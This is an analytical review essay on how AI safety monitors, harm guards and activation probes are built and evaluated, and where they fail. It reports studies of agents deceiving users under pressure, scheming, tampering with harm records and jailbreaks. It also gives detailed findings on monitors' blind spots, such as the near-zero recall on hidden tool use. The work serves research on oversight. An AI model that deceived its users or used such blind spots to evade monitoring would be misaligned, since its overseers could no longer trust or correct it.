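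These results come from a game with 1,024 theories. If specifying the true theory of a real deployment took 100 binary choices, a uniform prior would give that theory a weight of $2^{-100}$, and $\alpha$ would have to be below about $4 \times 10^{-32}$. A prior that gave the true theory more weight would allow a larger $\alpha$, but the developer would need a reason to believe in that prior.

Bengio and colleagues list six open problems:

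- limiting how much the monitor overestimates harm;
- computing the weights efficiently;
- finding the cautious theory quickly enough to check each action;
- working with partial theories, since a full theory of the world is too large;
- turning a description of harm in ordinary language into something with a probability;
- allowing for errors in the learned estimates, including any that the agent learns to exploit.

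They also consider an agent that tampers with the record of harm. One theory might predict when harm occurs and another when the system records it. The two agree until the first successful tampering, so earlier data can't distinguish them. A small enough $\alpha$ is likely to keep both. If it does, and the first theory counts tampering itself as harm, the monitor can block the first attempt. This is the best argument for a very cautious setting, though it has the same drawback as in the game.

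### Guaranteed safe AI

The Bayesian monitor is one version of a larger proposal. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call for AI systems with three additional parts:

- a world model, which describes how the system's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which gives a proof or a quantitative bound that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

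For a machine that makes DNA, the world model would relate molecular structures to disease, the specification would rule out sequences that could help produce pathogens or toxins, and the verifier would check each requested sequence. The AI system can remain a black box because the proof can be about its output.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which produces a proof short enough for people to read and check. Ordinary tests and automated searches for failures fall in levels 1 to 5. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can calculate after a finite time how much of the space of possible cases it has not yet covered.

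They argue that testing alone cannot give high assurance. Users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though testers had spent months evaluating it. An attacker can plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger. Conditions change after a test, and a deceptive system may recognise the test and behave well only during it. Adversaries may also be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs.

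If anything, they overstate what tests can show. They write that if a car drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles in the same conditions. But a car with exactly that failure rate has a 37% chance of completing the drive without a failure. Their bridge example is less convincing. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade. The drop shows the value of theory, but engineers achieved it without formal proofs about bridges.

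A proof about a world model also needs evidence that the model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model goes wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a system that provably meets its specification within the model will meet it in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. At $\epsilon = 0.1\%$, this lower bound is 98% over 20 steps but 37% over 1,000. The only way to estimate $\epsilon$ is to compare the model with the world.

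### The dispute over world models

Andrew Dickson's detailed critique centres on this gap. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the proposal's co-authors, quotes and answers it. Dickson's example is the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but they had no proof about the physical process of landing, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the program.

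Dickson argues that the most serious AI threats are far harder to model than a landing. Proving that a new virus is harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body, and proving that a chatbot will never misinform people would require predicting what they do with its answers. AI may soon help with writing proofs, but most of the difficulty is in building the models and specifications. If building those takes a superintelligent system, the help will come too late. Dickson adds that a buyer cannot easily confirm that a machine is the one described in the proof.

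The reply accepts that every guarantee concerns a model, but argues that the model only has to be sound, meaning that every claim in it is true. It doesn't have to be precise. For example, a model that gives only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature can still support a proof. Likewise, one could rule out infection by a virus without simulating a whole body, by checking each of the virus's proteins against the proteins on the surface of human cells and rejecting the virus if any pair might let it in. The reply admits that this test would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

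The reply proposes a second monitor for cases where the model is wrong. This monitor compares the model's predictions with incoming data and switches to a cautious backup controller if they diverge. The proof then only has to show that, for the next few steps, the backup could still bring the system to safety. The reply also suggests using cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware to link a proof to a particular machine.

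Soundness is a good substitute for precision, but someone still has to show that the approximate model includes what will really happen, just as Bengio and colleagues' monitor needs the true theory on its list. A developer can make this more likely by including more possibilities in the model, but then the verifier will reject more harmless actions, as the bandit experiment showed. The virus check also covers only infection, so a DNA sequence that codes for a toxin could pass it.

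One commenter on the reply, whom the team had offered co-authorship of the original proposal, calls the programme "vaporware" and says its scope shifts. According to this commenter, advocates limit the programme to closed, well-understood domains when they discuss whether it can work, but say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when they argue for its importance. Another commenter answers that the proposal was then less than a year old and that several funded projects should serve as tests. The first commenter also thinks that monitoring a system at runtime would be pointless if one had a guarantee. This seems wrong, because if the guarantee depends on a model, there is good reason to keep checking the model.

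The reply agrees with Dickson about chatbots, conceding that natural language is too open a domain for a formal specification of safety. It recommends the approach for domains such as electrical grids, supply chains and verified software. The approach therefore doesn't apply to monitors that judge whether a conversation is harmful, but it could still apply to monitors that control an agent's access to a well-defined system.

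### Where proof has worked

Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, are a good test of whether a proof improves real software. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) presents Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Over three years, the researchers used it to find and report more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently translated others into wrong code.

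CompCert is a C compiler with a formal proof of correctness. A paper quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) reports that the team found none of the middle-end bugs in CompCert that they had found in all the other compilers they tested. (The middle end is the stage between reading the source code and producing machine instructions.) The version of CompCert under development in early 2011 was also the only compiler in which Csmith found no wrong-code errors, after about six CPU-years of testing.

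Random tests can't show that CompCert has no such errors, but the comparison is still strong evidence because Csmith did not depend on the proof and had found wrong code in every rival. Yang and colleagues report wrong code from every compiler they tested, so an earlier version of CompCert had presumably failed too. If so, the proof did not protect the whole program from the start.

Other proofs have failed because they left out the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties, so they want proofs to cover the sensors and processors too.

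CompCert's success does not carry over easily to a harm monitor. A compiler has a precise specification, since the translated program must do what the original does, and people designed both languages. Nobody has written a comparably precise definition of a harmful answer.

### Why some perfect guards are impossible

Even a precise definition of harm may be impossible to enforce perfectly. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) considers a guard that reads a model's output and either blocks it or lets it through. A perfect guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. The paper proves that if the model can produce any finite string, such a guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always determines correctly whether an output is forbidden.

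Many policies about what a program does are undecidable. Suppose a guard could always tell whether a program will ever delete a user's files. For any program $e$, we could write a second program that simulates $e$ and deletes the files if $e$ stops. The guard could then determine whether $e$ stops by checking whether the second program ever deletes the files. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

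For an undecidable policy, every guard also makes infinitely many errors. If a guard made only finitely many, a developer could correct them with a list of exceptions and get a perfect guard, which would decide the policy. A guard that never lets a forbidden output through must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones.

However, infinitely many possible errors can have a tiny total probability. For any probability distribution over a model's outputs, some finite set of strings accounts for, say, at least 99.9% of the probability. A guard could pass the permitted strings in that set and block everything else. It would never let a forbidden output through, and it would block a permitted output at most 0.1% of the time. Amer and colleagues use this argument to show that the theorem does not rule out an average error arbitrarily close to zero. Their argument proves that such a guard exists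 but does not provide a practical way to build it.

The theorem does not strictly apply to deployed models either, because they have a maximum output length. Their possible outputs are therefore finite, and a lookup table could in principle classify them all. This doesn't help an engineer much, but it means that undecidability can't explain a particular product's errors. A low average error also doesn't limit the damage from someone who searches for the remaining mistakes.

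The paper is a first preprint, but its main results follow from well-established theorems by Turing, Gödel and Rice, so its relevance is more in doubt than its mathematics. It shows that no vendor can guarantee perfect enforcement for a broad class of policies, but it does not help a buyer choose between a monitor that misses 1% of attacks and one that misses 50%.

The most useful result for agents is Amer and colleagues' proof that a monitor is perfect if developers can list the harmful actions and the monitor can observe and stop each one. For example, such a monitor can stop a program just before it deletes files, even though nobody can always tell from a program's text whether it will do so. The guarantee does not hold if the harm lies in the content of a message, because the monitor must then judge the text before the agent sends it.

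### Rules over sequences of actions

Often no single action is harmful. A banking agent may look up a balance and make a transfer many times a day, and yet the same two steps may be part of a theft. Developers can write rules about sequences in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens and when. A typical rule is

$$\mathbf{G}\left(\text{trigger} \rightarrow \neg\,\mathbf{F}_{[1,5]}\,\text{completion}\right),$$

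which means that it must always be the case that, after the trigger, the forbidden completion does not happen within five steps. A simple program can check the rule as the agent runs.

Zhang (2026), in *Why Formal Monitors Fail*, tested a monitor with eight such rules. (Zhang's printed formula lacks the negation sign, which would turn the ban into a requirement, but the text makes the intention clear.) Zhang derived the rules from 847 attacks on GPT-4o mini in AgentDojo, then ran the same set of attacks against eight models. Recall varied enormously:

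| Model | Entropy of attack patterns (bits) | Zhang's upper limit on recall | Observed recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek chat | 0.19 | 98% | 75% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 97% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.31 | 95% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.38 | 93% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 | 84% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 79% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.64 | 31% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.81 | 27% | 6% |

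Zhang explains the differences with a bound. Sort the attack patterns by how common they are, with shares $p_1 \ge p_2 \ge \dots$. If each rule catches one pattern, a monitor with $n$ rules has

$$\text{recall} \le p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n.$$

A single rule can catch nearly all attacks if one pattern accounts for 96% of them, but eight rules can catch at most 8% if 100 patterns are equally common. Entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, measures how spread out the patterns are, and its correlation with recall across the eight models was −0.87.

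The bound is correct for rules that catch one pattern each, but Zhang applies it to any fixed set of patterns. A rule that blocked all transfers to new accounts could stop many patterns, though it would also raise more false alarms. High entropy also does not guarantee low recall. Suppose one pattern makes up 90% of attacks and about a million rare patterns share the other 10% equally. The entropy is then about 2.5 bits. Zhang's proposed test predicts recall below 20% when entropy is above 2 bits, but a single rule for the common pattern would catch 90% of attacks.

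Zhang measured the patterns only among attacks that the monitor had missed, so the limits in the table do not describe all attacks. On GPT-4o mini, nearly all of the missed attacks apparently shared one pattern. If so, one more rule might raise recall from 69% to about 99%, unless it caused too many false alarms. Zhang had already switched off two of the eight rules for that reason.

Of the 135 missed attacks for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Zhang grouped 54 into seven clusters and left the other 81 as one-off patterns. Eight rules, one for each cluster and one for a single one-off attack, could therefore catch 55 of the 135, or 41%, well above the supposed limit of 27%. The reported entropy of 2.81 bits matches seven equal clusters with the one-off attacks left out. Including them would raise it to about 5.9 bits. When Zhang derived new rules from attacks on Gemini itself, recall did not improve. Zhang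 attributes this to the limit, but the monitor's recall was 6%, 21 percentage points below it, so something else must have limited recall.

The large difference in recall between models is more credible than the explanation for it. However, the difference comes from one author and one benchmark, and it has not yet been replicated. If it is replicated, a developer who changes the model behind an agent will have to measure the monitor's recall again, even if the rules and the program that enforces them stay the same.

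## Tests on labelled data, familiar and unfamiliar

A monitor's recall can change with the model it watches, so developers have to measure it. They run the monitor on labelled cases and count its errors. How much they can learn from the count depends on where the harmful cases came from, who labelled them, and what the developers left out of training.

### Where cases and labels come from

The most realistic harmful cases are natural ones, which arise without anyone creating them on purpose. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected nearly natural cases from nine models. They set 477 everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as returning a purchase, and put each agent under pressure, for example with an official-looking notice or a file that would not open. The agent could always report honestly. Gemini 3.1 Pro misled the user in 24.8% of the runs that received a clear verdict,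 but Claude Opus 5 did so in none of 472. A well-behaved model may therefore produce no natural harmful cases for testing a monitor.

Developers can produce many more cases by seeding them, as Kramár and colleagues did when they hid harmful requests among code repositories. Researchers can also train a model to misbehave and collect what it does. According to *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), models fine-tuned to write insecure code can go on to misbehave on prompts unrelated to code. Such training gives researchers cases that nobody wrote by hand, though a model trained to misbehave may do so differently from one that learned to by accident.

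AgentDecept used a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, to label each run by voting three times. Gemini was also one of the nine models under test, and the team trained its probes on Gemini's labels, so a probe's score partly measures agreement with Gemini. AutoMonitor-Bench used stricter rules. For specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole in how a task is scored, two experts had to agree on the label. For sycophancy, the team kept a case only if the model answered correctly without a misleading hint and switched to the hinted answer with it. These rules make the labels more trustworthy, but they probably also remove many of the ambiguous cases that a deployed monitor would face.

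Labelling errors matter most at low false-alarm rates. If 1% of the cases labelled harmless are harmful, a perfect monitor will appear to have a false-alarm rate of 1%. Errors can also give a monitor a false advantage. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused. Monitors that read activations just before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the model's refusals. But the researchers had identified refusals by searching for set phrases, and part of the gain came from refusals that this search missed because they were worded differently.

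### What to hold out

The usual method is to train the monitor on most of the data, chosen at random, and test it on the rest. This estimates how well the monitor will do on new cases similar to those in the dataset. The estimate is too high if near-copies of a case appear in both the training and test data. This could easily happen with AgentDecept, whose 477 tasks are variants of only 257 originals.

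To test how a monitor handles harm that nobody foresaw, developers have to exclude a whole kind of harm from its training data. For example, they might train it on requests for dangerous information and test it on an agent that lies about its work. The results can be very different from those on a random split of the data. A random split is enough for a monitor with a narrow, well-understood job, but a developer who expects the monitor to catch new kinds of misbehaviour needs to test it on a kind of harm it wasn't trained on.

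The choice of harmless cases matters too, because a monitor can score perfectly just by detecting the word "explosives" if it appears in every harmful prompt and no harmless one. AutoMonitor-Bench therefore pairs each of its 1,505 misbehaving responses with a harmless response to the same request. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Schwarz in which probes' AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.69 when the harmful and harmless prompts were about the same topics.

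### A high AUROC with low recall

Zhang and colleagues trained probes to detect lies in their agents' reports. The probes read the activations of an open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the agents' transcripts. The probe for outright false claims reached an AUROC of 0.979 on runs by Gemini agents. With its threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught all 37 deceptive runs. At 2% it caught 21 of them (56.8%), and at 1% only 7 (18.9%).

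These figures are consistent because AUROC averages the monitor's recall over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, and rates below 2% make up only a fiftieth of that range.

The false-alarm rates in this test are also lower than they would be for whole runs, because Zhang and colleagues counted false alarms per harmless turn but catches per run. A run averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent from turn to turn, a rate of 2% per turn would flag about 28% of honest runs.

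The AUROC shows that the true figure must be much lower, assuming that it compares whole runs, as the reported counts suggest. At the 2% setting the probe missed 43.2% of deceptive runs, and every honest run it flagged scored higher than all of those. Only 2.1% of all pairs of deceptive and honest runs are in the wrong order, so the share of honest runs flagged is at most

$$\frac{0.021}{0.432} \approx 4.9\%.$$

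The false alarms must therefore cluster in a few runs. This argument doesn't limit how many honest runs would be flagged at the 5% setting, where the probe missed nothing. If errors were independent, that setting would flag 56% of honest runs.

The sample is also small, so catching 21 of 37 is compatible with a true recall of about 39% to 73%. The team also tried letting any of three probes raise the alarm, to cover omissions and evasive wording. This added only two deceptive runs to the test, but recall at the 5% setting fell to 29 of 39, presumably because the three probes had to share one limit on false alarms. Zhang and colleagues note that in earlier benchmarks, the performance of lie detectors varied with the type of lie.

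Medical researchers face the same problem with rare diseases. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on software for detecting early tumours in the gullet, cites an analysis showing that no single ranking measure is always best when cases are rare. The choice depends on how clinicians will use the software. For a monitor, this means reporting recall at the false-alarm rate its operators can tolerate, with both counted in the same units.

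### What a perfect score proves

Suppose a team seeds $k$ independent harmful cases and the monitor catches every one. If its true recall is $r$, the probability of this result is $r^k$. A monitor with 90% recall would catch 59 out of 59 only about 0.2% of the time, so a team that sees this result can safely rule out a recall of 90%. Ruling out every recall that would make a perfect score less than 5% likely leaves

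$$r \ge 0.05^{1/k}$$

with 95% confidence. The limit rises slowly with the number of cases:

| Cases, all caught | Recall is at least |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74.1% |
| 37 | 92.2% |
| 59 | 95.0% |
| 299 | 99.0% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

As a rule of thumb, if none of the $k$ cases is missed, the miss rate is at most about $3/k$. The last three sample sizes match those for the stricter conformal promise, because both depend on how likely it is that $k$ cases would all score above a threshold that misses too many. Allowing one miss raises the number of cases needed to support 95% recall from 59 to 93.

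The cases must be independent. If a team writes 20 attacks and makes 15 trivial rewordings of each, it has 300 cases, but the monitor may treat all 15 versions alike. In the worst case the test counts as only 20 cases, which supports a recall of 86% instead of 99%. The team must also fix the monitor and threshold before the test. If it finds a miss, retrains the monitor and reruns the same cases, a perfect score no longer supports the bound. A monitor that flags everything never misses an attack, so the result means little without a false-alarm rate.

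Most importantly, the bound covers only the population the test cases came from. Suppose a monitor catches all 299 test attacks, but attacks of those kinds make up only 80% of real harm. The test then supports an overall recall of only about 79%, because it contains no evidence about the other 20%. The bound also doesn't cover a model that detects the test and behaves differently in real use.

### Kinds of harm missing from training

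*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens outside that population, using a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution). Existing monitors have been trained on so much safety data that it is hard to find a kind of harm their training didn't cover, so the researchers trained their own monitors, called guard models, on 85,164 conversations that left out seven kinds of misbehaviour. A language-model judge checked a sample of the training data and usually found the excluded behaviours in less than 1% of conversations, and most of those matches were the judge's mistakes.

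The team set each threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. It also tested adding two detectors that measure how unusual a conversation is. One uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the text. The other uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a conversation's activations lie from those of safe training conversations, allowing for how much the latter normally vary. These are the results for guard models built on Gemma 2 9B:

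| Kind of harm | Recall of guard model | Recall with both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hiding tool use | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Feng and colleagues report that the detectors raised average recall from 38.8% to 45.7%, but both averages include familiar harm. Over the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, average recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%, a slightly larger gain than the published one but from a lower starting level.

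Recall ranged from almost nothing to 90% across new kinds of harm, so neither average predicts performance on the next one. The guard model flagged insecure code and lies about tools less often than it flagged ordinary safe conversations, so it caught fewer of them than flagging 1% of conversations at random would. In the training data, tool calls always succeeded and were always safe, and Feng and colleagues suggest that the guard model learned to treat all of them as safe.

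The detectors also flag unusual conversations that are harmless. When the team translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them, but with both detectors it flagged 97.8%. If 5% of a company's harmless traffic were this unfamiliar, its overall false-alarm rate would rise from 1% to nearly 6%. The guard model alone would probably also catch more harmful conversations if it were allowed that many false alarms.

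When developers know which harmless traffic is missing, they can reduce false alarms by adding a few examples of it. Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data behind the Mahalanobis detector cut false alarms on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6% without lowering average recall. The perplexity detector on its own raised average recall on the unfamiliar kinds to 36.3% and flagged 10.9% of the Swahili conversations, far fewer than the Mahalanobis detector did before this addition.

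To test whether training on more kinds of harm would help, the team trained guard models on six of the seven excluded kinds and tested them on the remaining one. They compared the results with the combined detections of separate models, each trained on one of the six. This comparison separates the benefit of diverse training data from the benefit of including one kind similar to the test kind. Diversity helped substantially with scheming and hidden tool use, but made little difference to most of the other kinds.

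AutoMonitor-Bench reports a more worrying result, that training a monitor on one kind of harm made it worse at detecting another. Yang and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to recognise safety violations in code. Its miss rate on these violations fell from 59% to 0%, with only 3% false alarms, but its miss rate on specification gaming in code rose to 86%. Training on the team's full set of 153,581 examples raised the miss rate on specification gaming from 49% before any training to 70%.

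Part of this decline may come from the model raising alarms less readily. Training on the full set also lowered false alarms overall, and a higher threshold for raising an alarm would likewise produce fewer false alarms and more misses. The model gave only yes-or-no answers, so the test can't fully separate a higher threshold from a loss of ability. Training the model on sycophancy in question answering made it raise alarms more readily. Miss rates fell across almost all kinds of misbehaviour, but false-alarm rates were between 64% and 93%, so the lower miss rates are not good evidence of generalisation.

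The same trade-off appeared among the benchmark's 22 untrained models, where those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). Asking models to quote evidence for an alarm reduced misses on safety violations but sharply increased false alarms. Comparing monitors by recall alone would therefore favour those that raise alarms most readily.

### When the model changes

A probe can also become outdated when developers update the model whose activations it reads. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated this with a toxicity classifier that reads embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text. They trained the classifier on a balanced set of 10,000 online comments, using two small Qwen models, then perturbed the test embeddings without retraining it. AUROC fell from about 85% to 50%, which is chance.

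As the classifier failed, its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and its confidence was above 0.8 in 72% of its errors. Teams that watched only average confidence could easily miss such a failure, so they would need fresh labelled cases after each update.

The headline claim, that a change of about one degree in the direction of an embedding is enough to cause this collapse, is doubtful. In the main version of the experiment, Sahoo and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.02$ to each coordinate of an embedding of length 1. With 896 coordinates, the typical length of the noise is

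$$0.02 \times \sqrt{896} \approx 0.6,$$

which turns the embedding by about 31 degrees. If the team applied its formula as written, the perturbation was large.

The team also reports that AUROC fell to roughly chance for every type of perturbation at the largest size tested, which is harder to explain. In one version, the team added the same vector to every embedding. This should shift every score by nearly the same amount and leave their order almost unchanged, so AUROC should barely fall.

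Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may change embeddings differently from their simulation. The study is a good reason to retest a probe after every update, but it doesn't show how often updates make probes fail. A better experiment would be to train a probe on one version of a model and test it on the next.

### Where probes have held up

The most practical favourable evidence comes from the Gemini probes. Kramár and colleagues trained them to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using short attacks and conversations that turned malicious over several turns. They left long prompts, known jailbreaks and attacks rewritten by another model out of training. The table compares miss rates for the simple averaging probe and the probe the team selected:

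| Attacks | In training? | Averaging probe missed | Selected probe missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Yes | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Over several turns | Yes | 63.3% | 26.3% |
| In long prompts | No | 99.1% | 3.0% |
| Known jailbreaks | No | 70.5% | 2.4% |
| Rewritten as a story by Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 47.6% | 42.5% |

The selected probe was trained on conversations over several turns, but it did better on long prompts and known jailbreaks, which were missing from its training data. It handled long prompts well because it scores short windows of text, which avoids the dilution that comes with averaging. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, with a miss rate of 1.3%, but took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. The short-window design is the best case for combining theory with tests, because the theory led to a solution that didn't need long training prompts, and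 the test confirmed that it worked. But long prompts were a problem the team had anticipated, unlike the excluded harms in MOOD.

The test was also demanding because it included harmless requests that resembled attacks, such as a question about how a famous data breach happened, and because its ordinary prompts came from a different Google product from those in training. Cybersecurity experts curated and labelled both the lookalikes and the short attacks. The selected probe flagged 6.7% of the lookalikes and 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. The team chose this probe after seeing how all the designs performed on the test data, so the figures may be slightly too favourable, but this could hardly explain a drop from 99% to 3%.

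On the team's weighted measure of error, the selected probe had an error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to judge the same requests. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. Using the probe for most cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the 8% where the probe was least certain gave a lower error than using either alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. These findings informed the probes in public versions of Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues don't claim to have solved the problem of rewritten attacks, jailbreaks or conversations over several turns.

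*Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) also reports that safety probes trained on one collection of prompts did fairly well on others with different styles and expressions of harm. Recall stayed high, but in one collection where only about 7% of cases were toxic, many of the alarms were false at the standard threshold of 0.5. The threshold needed resetting for the new data.

Probes may also need fewer harmful examples than developers have assumed. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples, which were spam emails in one task and dishonest answers in the other. They compared adding an equal number of negative examples with adding all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty).

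Using all the negative examples worked better on average. Among the five best types of probe, it raised AUROC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. Recall at a 1% false-alarm rate rose by 9.3 percentage points on spam and 3.4 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gain in AUROC nearly disappeared. Developers usually have plenty of harmless traffic, so they can make this improvement with little extra effort.

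Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write extra spam examples. Doubling the positives this way raised recall by about 10 points, roughly as much as doubling the real ones. Multiplying the positives by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, apparently because the probes began to learn the language model's writing style. Larger models tended to need fewer positive examples, although the trend was uneven.

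These results do not fully support the word "reliable" in the paper's title. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that spam is an easy concept for a language model, and they kept only emails that the model classified correctly. When they tested the email probes on text-message spam, the probes trained on all the negatives had recall about 3 points lower than those trained on balanced data, though their AUROC was slightly higher.

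A probe trained on a handful of examples also needs labelled examples for testing. The team had many more labelled spam emails and dishonest answers in reserve, so it could measure recall precisely. A developer who has found only 20 real cases of a rare misbehaviour might train on 10 and test on the other 10. Even if the probe catches all 10, the developer can be 95% confident only that its recall is at least 74%.

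## Ablations: does the mathematics do the work?

A labelled test measures how well a whole monitor works, but doesn't show which part of it is responsible. A monitor with an elegant theory may have high recall because of a better training set. People rely on the theory when they decide how far to trust the monitor on untested cases, so they need to know how much the theory contributes to its performance. An ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one component, can show this.

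### Replacing one component

To ablate a monitor's mathematics, a team replaces the mathematical component with something trivial or random, such as a plain average or a random direction. Both versions get the same training data, computing budget and number of tuning attempts. The team sets both thresholds to give the same false-alarm rate on the same harmless cases, then compares recall on the same test cases.

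Teams can easily neglect to tune the baseline as much as their own method. If noise gives each measured recall a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the highest-scoring of 50 equally good versions will look about 4.5 points better than it is. A team that tries 50 versions of its own method and one version of the baseline can therefore measure an improvement even if the two methods are equally good.

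The figures in this table are invented. A company has replaced a plain probe trained on old data with a monitor that has both a new mathematical score and new training data. The table gives recall on 400 harmful cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%:

| Score (invented figures) | Old training data | New training data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain probe | 52% | 70% |
| Mathematical score | 54% | 73% |

The company could truthfully announce that its new monitor raised recall from 52% to 73%, but the new data alone would have produced 18 of those 21 points, and the mathematical score added only 3. Suppose that, with the new data, the mathematical score caught 30 cases that the plain probe missed and missed 18 that the probe caught. The 95% interval for the score's contribution would then run from about −0.4 to 6.4 points, so the mathematics may add nothing.

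Even this interval is slightly too narrow, because it leaves out the uncertainty in the thresholds. With 999 harmless calibration cases, the true false-alarm rate of a threshold set for 1% has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. The team can allow for this by resampling the calibration cases as well as the test cases.

### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a well-studied example of a method whose mathematics contributed less than its inventors hoped. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* as a way to find out, without labelled answers, what a language model internally represents as true. They hoped such methods could eventually detect lies, even on questions people cannot check.

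The method relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For each yes-or-no question $q$, it creates a contrast pair, which consists of a text $x^+$ that answers "Yes" and a text $x^-$ that answers "No". It reads the model's activations on both texts and subtracts the average activation of each group, to remove the difference between the two words themselves. It then trains a linear probe that gives each text a probability $p$ of being true, and minimises this loss, averaged over all pairs:

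$$L = \left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term rewards consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 50% every time, so the second term rewards confidence. Probabilities of 90% and 10% give a loss of 0.01, while 50% and 50% give 0.25. Probabilities of 90% and 80%, which rate both answers as likely true, give 1.13.

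The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two answers means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and reported the higher accuracy. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models and ten datasets. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each option came up equally often, averaged 67.2%, and a probe trained on labelled answers averaged 83.7%.

In another experiment, the team began each prompt with a series of wrong answers. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. Burns and colleagues mention in a footnote that a series of correct answers affected the models similarly, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. If it did, the experiment doesn't show that CCS can recover knowledge missing from a model's answers.

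### A proof that any feature can satisfy the loss

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy the consistency condition. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy it. Let $h(q)$ be any such property, for example 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 if it has an odd number. Define a probe by $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$. Its loss on each pair is

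$$\left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 + \min\{h,\, 1-h\}^2 = 0,$$

because $h$ is always 0 or 1. The loss can't be negative, so no probe can do better, and yet this one only counts letters.

Their second theorem shows that, for any probe and any set of questions, a second probe can have the same loss but give the opposite answers to those questions. The second probe replaces both of the first probe's probabilities for each of those questions with 1 minus their values. This leaves the consistency term unchanged. It also leaves the confidence term unchanged, after a small correction that makes that term treat probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike.

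Farquhar and colleagues point out that their theorems show only that such probes exist. Training may not find them, and a linear probe may be unable to express them. The second limit matters little when the activations have more coordinates than there are training texts, because a linear probe can then usually fit any set of answers. On new questions, though, the probe can only track properties that the activations encode. There may be many of these, and nothing in the loss favours truth over the others.

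The mathematics behind CCS was sound, since truth does satisfy the consistency condition. The mistake was to assume that only truth satisfies it. Any monitor whose theory lists properties that harm or deception should have could rest on the same mistake.

### What the probes found instead

Farquhar and colleagues tested which features CCS finds in practice, using film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt and trained 50 probes from different random starting points. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, which is chance, and many probes identified the added word perfectly.

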